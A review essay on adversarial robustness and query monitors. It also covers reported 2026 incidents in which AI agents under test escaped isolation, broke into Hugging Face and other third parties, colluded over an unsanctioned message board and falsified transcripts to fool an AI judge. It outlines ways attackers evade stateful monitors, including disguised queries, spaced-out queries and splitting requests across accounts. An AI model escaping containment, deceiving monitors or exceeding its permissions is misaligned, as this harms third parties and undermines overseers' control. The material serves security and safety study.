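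Later papers can make the evidence look stronger than it is by repeating earlier claims. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, but it cites work by Apruzzese and others for this and adds no new observations. It does give two plausible reasons why attackers might not use gradients: outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients, and such detectors aren't built to answer outsiders' queries.

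A company can partly correct for undetected attacks by auditing its own system. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, including the confident ones. The checkers only need to notice that an answer is wrong, even if they don't recognise the attack. If they check 3,000 random decisions and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that successful attacks make up less than 0.1% of all decisions.

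Raff and colleagues also work out when robust training is worth the loss in accuracy, using much the same break-even calculation as the earlier one for CIFAR-10. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, the robust model is 7.59 percentage points worse (Bunzel's average gap for CIFAR-10) and 0.1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model is then the better choice only if a successful attack does more than about 87 times as much harm as an ordinary error. This calculation leaves out the extra cost of training the robust model, and it relies on the generous assumption that the model can handle whatever method the attackers choose.

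For a spam filter, this is a strong case against robust training, since one more spam message does little harm. An audit provides less evidence about rare, valuable attacks. If one input in a million is an attack, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including one. The fraud against the Chinese tax system shows how much a few successful attacks can be worth.

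## Experiments on monitored systems: detecting and answering an attacker

An audit finds attacks that have already succeeded. A company can also watch for the failed attempts that usually come first, because most attack programs try many inputs before one works. Standard robustness tests give the attacker unlimited queries to an isolated model, and no defender notices or responds. Failures in these tests may therefore overstate the danger to a real system.

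Eykholt and colleagues blame this on a double standard. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand attackers who know how it works, even if they use attacks that haven't been invented yet, but let attack papers assume that the attacker already has the model. As a result, researchers seldom study ordinary security measures. All 31 defences against evasion in IBM's open-source robustness toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs.

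Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital worker who wants to open a patient's records without alerting software that flags unusual access. The attacker knows the software's internals and some or all of the access log. A week's log has about 82,000 entries, and in the partial-knowledge version the attacker knows 30% of them, or nearly 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140 entries a week. That may be too low, since it assumes one entry per patient, but even 1,400 would be far fewer than 25,000. An attacker with help from the hospital's technical staff could know that much, but could then probably bypass the software altogether.

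A login page locks an account after several wrong passwords, and Eykholt and colleagues ask why a model should allow unlimited guesses. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacks they made with full access to deployed systems that had millions of users. Their experience supports limiting guesses, because even attackers who knew every component thoroughly seldom succeeded on the first attempt.

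### A monitor that stores 50 queries

Eykholt and colleagues tested the idea on their two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one ordinarily trained and one adversarially trained. The white-box attacker used PGD and the black-box attacker used Square Attack, which tries random changes to square areas of the picture. Each attack ran on 100 pictures that the model had classified correctly. Without a monitor, both attackers eventually got both models to mislabel every picture.

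The researchers then added a monitor that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm if a new one was too similar to any of them. The monitor checks for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial picture, so it doesn't have to determine whether any single picture is adversarial. To win, the attacker now had to get a wrong label before the alarm went off.

They tried three ways of measuring similarity. One looked for pictures within 8/255 of each other in the L-infinity norm. The other two compared hashes, short codes computed from a picture. One hash method, from *Blacklight* (2020), rounds the pixel values and hashes many segments of the picture, so two pictures that differ only slightly still share many codes.

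| Model | Attack | Wins, no monitor | Wins, L-infinity monitor | Wins, simple hash monitor | Wins, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 100 | 35 | 49 | 41 |
| Adversarially trained | PGD | 100 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Ordinary | Square Attack | 100 | 34 | 17 | 24 |
| Adversarially trained | Square Attack | 100 | 24 | 8 | 13 |

The two defences reinforce each other. Against PGD, adversarial training alone protected none of the 100 pictures and Blacklight alone protected 59, but together they protected 93. A monitor needs at least two similar queries to compare, so it can't detect the attacker's first attempt, which was often enough to defeat the ordinary model. Adversarial training raised the average number of rounds PGD needed from 2.2 to 6.9, and Blacklight usually detected the attack in the second round.

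The PGD results are less realistic than the Square Attack results. An attacker who has the model's internals can run PGD on a private copy and send only the finished image, so the monitor would have nothing to compare it with.

The 100 wins without a monitor are also hard to reconcile with the adversarially trained model's accuracy in the same paper, 82.60% on clean pictures and 51.59% under PGD. An attacker who kept to the budget should have failed on about 62 of the 100 pictures. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps each round started from the previous round's picture, so the changes added up to more than the budget. The comparison between monitored and unmonitored attacks is still informative, but the 100 wins don't measure robustness within the budget.

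### Spacing out and disguising the queries

An attacker who suspects a monitor can send harmless pictures between attack rounds to push earlier attempts out of the monitor's memory. Eykholt and colleagues tried this against Blacklight and the adversarially trained model.

| Harmless rounds between attack rounds | PGD wins | Square Attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 15 | 20 | 19 |
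| 35 | 25 | 23 |

Eykholt and colleagues write that the attacker succeeds almost 100% of the time with a gap larger than 35, but their table stops at 35, where the attacker succeeds about a quarter of the time. A sharp rise would make more sense at a gap of 50, when the previous attack picture leaves the memory. The Square Attack results at 35 also add up to only 90 trials. The table shows that spacing helps the attacker, but not how well it works once the gap is long enough.

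Square Attack needed about 15 rounds on average against this model, so putting 50 harmless queries between rounds would add some 700 to the attack's own 72. If the attacker underestimates how many past queries the monitor stores, the alarm goes off, and the defender can then block the account or make the monitor more sensitive. The defender can also store more queries. Blacklight's developers proposed keeping every user's queries for a day, and estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each daily reset.

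Monitors are more vulnerable to attackers who disguise their queries than to attackers who are patient. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed both the original query monitor and a way to evade it, which is to alter each query so that it no longer resembles the others but still gets a useful answer. Blacklight resisted simple versions of this attack. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then pointed out that each rejection gives the attacker information about what the monitor counts as similar. Attacks that used this information succeeded almost 100% of the time against four monitors, including Blacklight. Standard attacks had almost always failed against the best of the four. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the attacker still needs extra queries to learn what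 the monitor counts as similar, and risks detection while doing so.

A more sensitive monitor catches more disguised queries but also flags more innocent ones. Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms when they ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. But research datasets contain few near-duplicates, while a security camera sends thousands of almost identical frames. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) therefore add a second check. An attack program chooses each query based on the last answer, so the model's confidence scores follow a pattern over time. They expect ordinary camera frames to lack this pattern. Their monitor detected all the attacks in their tests, including Feng and colleagues' method, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared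 with 42% for an earlier monitor.

The same contest has begun with language models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that each automated jailbreak took 660,000 to 800,000 queries to develop. The queries set off many flags, but the accounts used were exempt from bans. The paper recommends monitoring queries in batches. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that groups queries with similar meanings and has a second model judge each group. It reduced one attack's success rate from 77% to 0% and another's from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time. In these tests, an attack counted as successful if the defence let a harmful request through; the researchers did not check whether the answer was useful.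 They also found that an attacker could get harmless topics blocked for other users, which means attackers can exploit automatic responses.

### Attacks that leave no suspicious history

No query monitor can stop an input that works the first time. An attacker can send varied, innocent-looking queries, use the answers to train a copy of the model, and develop the attack on the copy. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this problem but offer no solution. The attack may not transfer to the real model, but failed attempts need not look alike, so the monitor may not connect them. If the classifier runs on the attacker's own computer, as an ad blocker or antivirus program does, the attacker can test attacks where the defender can't see them.

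Monitoring also does nothing against Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack, because the unmodified pictures have nothing in common for the monitor to detect. Adversarial training makes this attack easier, so combining it with monitoring, which worked best against PGD, does worse against this attack than the ordinary model.

An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts. Chen and colleagues' monitor made this easy because it kept a separate history for each account. Blacklight compares queries from all users, but it looks for near-copies. People who misuse a language model can split a harmful task into different requests that each look innocent, and send them from different accounts.

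Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for such attacks. It groups related conversations across accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, compared with 55% for the best monitor that judged each conversation separately. Both monitors wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 of the 27,200 in one such simulation. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer on a real service. Six testers who could see the monitor's workings attacked it for two months, and the researchers used the results to improve it. The researchers concluded that the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem.

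Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on what any such monitor can do in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. They may belong to three strangers with innocent purposes or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. If the service sees exactly the same requests and account details in both cases, no monitor can tell the cases apart, however well it understands the requests.

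How much this matters depends on whether ordinary users also make such requests from new accounts. If they use long-standing accounts, the service can be stricter with new ones. Otherwise, stopping the attacker means refusing ordinary users as well. Suppose the service can't distinguish the attacker's requests from these harmless ones and is willing to refuse 1% of the harmless ones. If refusals are independent, an attacker who needs four answers would get all four on the first try about 96% of the time, and could retry any request that was refused.

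Sun and colleagues prove that retries bring the attacker's success rate close to 100% whenever the service keeps wrongful refusals below a fixed low limit, even if new accounts had previously stood out. In their experiments, ten monitoring policies either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests. They suggest making new accounts costly or gathering evidence that the requests lack, for example by linking accounts to real identities.

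### Repairing the defence after an attack

A defender who doesn't detect an attacker's preparation can still limit how long the attack works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six types of jailbreak against three language models. The defender received one successful example of each type. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defender retrained an input filter on them.

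New jailbreaks of the same types then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and variants the filter had not been trained on succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Much of this drop came from the imitations, since the average success rate over both groups was 12% when the defender retrained on the original examples alone and 1.3% when the imitations were included. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

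The variants in this test were fixed in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained filter and tried again. In KataGo's case, the developers fixed the original ring trap, but a retrained adversary found another version. Peng and colleagues' results are good evidence that one example can protect against close variants of an attack, but they provide little evidence about how long the protection lasts.

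Peng and colleagues name several conditions for relying on rapid response. Someone must notice a jailbreak soon after it appears, which their experiment assumes. The company must be able to update its defence quickly. And a single failure must not do great harm, because the first attacker gets through before the defence is updated.

The second condition is harder to meet if the fault is in the main model. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software often depended on a model's outputs following a particular pattern, so a company might have to run the old and new versions side by side until it had enough new data. Known weaknesses could therefore remain for a long time. Evtimov and colleagues recommend leaving the model alone and updating separate guards around it, as Peng and colleagues did with their filter.

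### Which conclusions depend on a fixed defender

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) compared attackers and defenders that could learn with ones that couldn't. It used two black-box attacks on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier: BAGS, which searches randomly, and HSJA, which estimates where the model's answer changes. The attacker had up to 5,000 queries to get a chosen wrong label with a limited change to the picture.

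When the monitor flagged a query as a possible attack, it returned the second most likely label instead of rejecting the query, so the attacker got no clear sign of detection. Attackers that could learn adjusted their search and their disguises by trial and error, and defenders that could learn adjusted the similarity threshold at which a query counted as suspicious.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS succeeds | HSJA succeeds |
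|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No monitor | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | No monitor | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed monitor | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed monitor | 93% | 85% |
| Learning | Monitor that learned earlier, then stopped | 30% | 2% |
| Learning | Learning, attacker's best result | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning, defender's best result | 0% | 1% |

A fixed monitor performed almost perfectly against standard attacks but failed against attacks that learned. A monitor that also kept learning recovered most of the lost performance. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures never fell by more than about a third of a percentage point. However, only one attack ran at a time and about half of all queries came from the attacker, which makes an attack much easier to spot than it would be on a busy service.

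A model that fails under unlimited queries may still hold up in use when the defender can respond. An attacker who has to search through the defender's own service may get caught first or find the search too expensive. An attack that works today may also stop working, since companies such as Facebook can respond to large-scale attacks within hours or days. In Anthropic's public trial of its classifiers, no attacker fully succeeded for five days, which would have given a company time to study the failed attempts and make changes.

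The case against monitors is also weaker when the defender can respond. Feng et al. and Sabolić et al. beat monitors whose rules stayed the same throughout the attack, so their results don't show that an attacker would keep winning if the defender revised the rules.

The conclusions about fixed defenders still hold when the defender cannot respond before the harm is done, as when an attacker prepares on a copy of the model or needs to succeed only once. A monitor adds little in these cases, so safety depends on how well the model handles the attacker's input and on how much harm the rest of the system lets a wrong answer cause.

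## AI agents as attackers: tests and incidents

Few criminals will bother with an attack that takes weeks of an expert's time, and that alone gives a defender some safety. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Agents can now do some of the expert's work for the price of the computing power. A defence that has held up for years may therefore have done so partly because attacking it took so much expert time.

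### Breaking published defences

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break published defences against adversarial images, a task that robustness researchers do themselves. The researchers searched 612,495 papers and selected 211 different defences with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, but they got 51 implementations working. They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which reimplements known defences in short, readable code.

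For each defence, the agent gets the source code, a program that runs the classifier correctly, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the budget is the usual L-infinity norm of 8/255. The agent must return 1,000 altered images within this budget. The researchers count a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

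General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through the problem in four steps:

1. Get the defended classifier to run on a picture.
2. Rewrite the classifier so that the program can compute a useful gradient.
3. Attack with a single step of the fast gradient sign method.
4. Extend that to many steps, as in PGD.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the paper, completed step 1 for 31 of the 51 real defences, step 2 for 22, step 3 for 13 and step 4 for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at step 1, before it had attacked anything, because it couldn't get the defence's code to work. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

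The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added newer models.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

An agent's success on tidy exercises is a poor guide to what it can do with real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

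A success in this benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence fails, because the researchers may have run some defences in a weaker form than their designers intended. The models could also have memorised attacks that other researchers had published on some of the defences, but this probably had little effect, since giving an agent the published attack didn't significantly improve its results.

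These scores are from 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that agents had designed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining ideas from those methods.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether an agent can carry out a small-perturbation attack, not whether it would choose one. The agent gets full access to the model and has to keep to the budget. The benchmark does show how little such an attack can cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fees came to $0.51 per defence, and it broke 13% of the real ones, which works out at about $4 for each real defence broken. (This leaves out the researchers' own work in building the agent.)

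### An attack on a signature scheme

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check who wrote a message or published a program. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

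Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The attack cuts HAWK's effective key size in half. For the smallest version, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers could restore the old level of security by doubling the key size, but that would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

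HAWK is relevant here as a fixed defense that anyone could study for as long as they liked, although it isn't a classifier and its attackers have no perturbation budget. Its reputation, like a robust accuracy figure, depended on the best attack anyone had found. Two years without a break could therefore reflect limited effort by reviewers as well as HAWK's strength.

The reviewers weren't working on HAWK full time, so comparing 60 hours with two years doesn't measure relative speed. The $100,000 covers only this one success. Anthropic reports much smaller gains against several other algorithms, including the Salsa20 cipher and the SHA-1 hash function.

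### Will attackers stay simple?

If attackers use simple methods because they cost less, they could change methods as skilled work gets cheaper. Most of the field evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents could do this kind of work.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that some attacks by AI agents can roughly cover their own costs. In October 2025, its researchers ran agents on 2,849 recently launched smart contracts (programs that hold and pay out digital money) with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, and the resulting attacks were worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. If the price of computing halved, the same search would make a profit of nearly $2,000.

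The search cost about $1.22 per contract. At that price, an attacker can afford to examine every target instead of guessing which ones are weak. Obscurity no longer protects systems that were once safe because no expert would spend a day on them.

AI agents lower the cost of crude attacks as well as skilled ones. A phisher who can blur a logo for almost nothing has no reason to pay even $4 for a gradient attack. Agents that are good at ordinary hacking may make attackers even less likely to target the classifier, since stealing a password or breaking into the server could become the cheapest way in. Falling costs therefore don't make small-perturbation attacks more attractive than the alternatives, and they make skilled attacks more likely mainly where simple ones fail or the prize is large.

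Ordinary security measures still make attacks by AI agents harder. In *PACEbench* (October 2025), every model scored zero against targets behind an up-to-date web firewall. *ExploitGym* (May 2026) tests whether agents can turn security flaws into working attacks. With standard defences switched off and two hours allowed per task, Claude Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 120. Switching the defences on cut success rates substantially, but not to zero. The two benchmarks used different defences, so comparing their results doesn't show how fast agents are improving.

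### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and from one another, but many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

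Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break using the flaw the task specifies. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the transcripts suggest they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered public models or datasets.

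In late June and early July, agents in OpenAI's tests took over an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI closed that route on July 5 and 6 and restarted the tests on July 7. From July 8, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. KataGo's developers had a similar experience with the ring trap.

A monitoring tool had also alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Unlike a fixed defender, OpenAI could in principle detect and respond to an attack, but it responded too late to prevent the break-in.

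### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. In September 2026 it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases of Claude models getting into real systems. The table compares them with the OpenAI case.

| Agents | Outcome | Surface they acted on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Compromised part of Hugging Face and copied private code | A package service, exposed credentials and software that processes datasets |
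| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A public software repository and leaked credentials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | The company's own systems |
| An internal Anthropic model | Broke into third parties' accounts, then stopped | Accounts unrelated to the test |
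| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | Systems unrelated to the test |

In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One outside company built all the tests, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

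Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on July 30 and covered three of the cases. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

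### What the incidents can show

These agents acted on the systems around their task, including package services, accounts and databases, and none needed to fool an image classifier with a small change. OpenAI's agents expected an AI judge to check their transcripts for cheating, so they tampered with the evidence, developing ways to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the ones they noticed were small tests. As in the Chinese tax fraud, robustness to small input changes wouldn't protect a judge from false evidence.

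The incidents show that agents can break into real organisations without a person directing each step. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes that in earlier attacks people used AI only for parts of the job, such as writing code or phishing emails.

These cases are much weaker evidence of how often this will happen. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs in which the model might have had internet access, and its first three cases involved six of them, or about one run in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The rate depends so heavily on the situation that none of these rates predicts what agents will do elsewhere.

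The sample is also unusual because these agents had orders to hack something, and the companies had switched off safeguards to measure their full ability. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A later search of 481 million transcripts, many from other kinds of work, found no further cases as serious. But companies can report only the cases they find. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

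McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, argues that the break-ins reflect poor containment more than a new kind of attacker, and that the outcome still depends on long-established security basics. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four cases. But many useful agents can't be isolated because they need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

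The incidents are weak evidence about how an attacker would fare against a prepared defender. No one had set out to attack Hugging Face, and its staff had no warning. A criminal with the same agents could choose the target and plan ahead, but would have to avoid getting caught and would probably have less computing power than OpenAI.

### Narrow services against open-ended agents

Some people hope to use AI to defend against AI. In a well-known version of this idea, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people could build advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than as general agents pursuing their own broad goals. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating, designing a machine or developing more services. Separate services could compete with and check one another, and Drexler thinks people could easily prevent them from colluding.

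Drexler expects such services to reduce several risks from more agent-like systems, but not to solve the problem of controlling them. He also warns that the services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (Alexander, 2019) likewise describes both a possible defence against rogue AI and a danger of misuse.

Spam filters and monitors that check an agent's actions are both narrow services, and research on adversarial examples suggests that both will have faults an attacker can find by searching. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and colleagues (2023) use this to argue against relying on AI overseers. Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe use helper systems to train or check it, but Gleave and colleagues knew of no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem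 and had withstood a well-resourced attack. If the main system exploits a fault in its helper, the helper will approve behaviour that it should have stopped.

The main system can learn to exploit a helper's errors without planning to. Suppose the helper scores the main system's answers during training and overrates those that sound confident. Training will then make the main system sound more confident, whether or not it is right. The training process acts as the attacker because it searches for whatever gets a high score.

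Gleave and colleagues therefore judged the risk by whether the main system would be able to exploit the helper and whether it would have an incentive to. These are some of their ratings:

| How people use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To score the main system's behaviour in training | Medium | High | High |
| To help people supervise work they can't easily judge | Medium | High | High |
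| To audit a system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An auditor is safer because the main system isn't rewarded for fooling it, may have no information about what the auditor checks, and can't practise against it. Small-perturbation tests usually give the attacker all the information and practice that an auditor can deny it.

In 2023, Gleave and colleagues gave their personal estimates of whether adversarial robustness would be solved: a 20% chance before AI transforms society, 45% afterwards and 35% never. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They were more hopeful about methods that would still work when some of the AI components failed.

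### Overseers in the 2026 incidents

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning would have missed it, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. This failure is more worrying because the model was apparently not trying to deceive anyone, and a deliberate attacker could presumably mislead the monitor at least as well.

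Other monitors did better. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour. The hacking classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers that screen agents' actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. One narrow check can therefore catch what another misses. But Anthropic ran these tests on cases it already knew, in which the agents hadn't tried to evade the monitors, so the results don't show how well the monitors would work against an adaptive attack.

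Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on an AI overseer to analyse the transcripts, because there were far too many to read in the time they had. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved in the break-in. Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they couldn't rule it out.

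The message board is also relevant to Drexler's view of collusion. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, even though their reasoning showed they recognised the attack was out of bounds. These agents were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks, and their training may have taught them to collaborate. Drexler's services would be more varied and have narrower tasks. The case shows the danger of using copies of a model to check one another, but it doesn't show that different services with no shared channel would collude.

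### Defenders with AI

Defenders can use AI as well. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and worked out what had happened largely with its own AI. It first tried leading commercial models, but Axios reports that their safeguards blocked requests to analyse the malware. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers without those restrictions. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can therefore slow down defenders, who need to prepare an alternative in advance.

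Adding narrow services around the model has also made agents harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In browser tests, the rate fell to zero with two extra services that scan incoming material for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions, respectively. The second can prevent harm even when an attack on the model succeeds.

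Defenders can also often search for attacks first. HAWK's designers received the attack in June, more than a month before Anthropic published it, and no real system depended on HAWK. A company can likewise run agents on its own software before releasing it. *Claudini* suggests testing proposed defences automatically with agents that design attacks on language models.

How much this helps depends on how many flaws the defender fixes. Suppose an attacker has found ten flaws in a program, and the defender independently finds and fixes 90% of the program's flaws. The chance that at least one of the attacker's ten still works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the defender fixes 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. The defender's odds are better if both sides use similar models, because they will tend to find the same flaws.

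In 2026, fixing flaws was harder than finding them. Anthropic writes that language models find so many bugs that the people who check and repair them struggle to keep up. Claude took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. An attacker can skip much of this checking by trying the attack, but a defender has to check each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and get everyone to install it.

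Learned models are even harder to repair. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) points out that short code patches can't make them free of errors, because their behaviour comes from learned weights, not explicit instructions. This strengthens the case for putting ordinary software guards around a model, since those guards are easier to repair.

Defenders also decide what an agent can reach, how many attempts it gets and which actions need a person's approval. OpenAI had this control in July but gave thousands of agents access to one shared package service, which they used both to communicate with each other and to escape. OpenAI now concludes that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. Two barriers that each stop 90% of attacks let 1% through if they fail independently, but 10% if the same weakness opens both.
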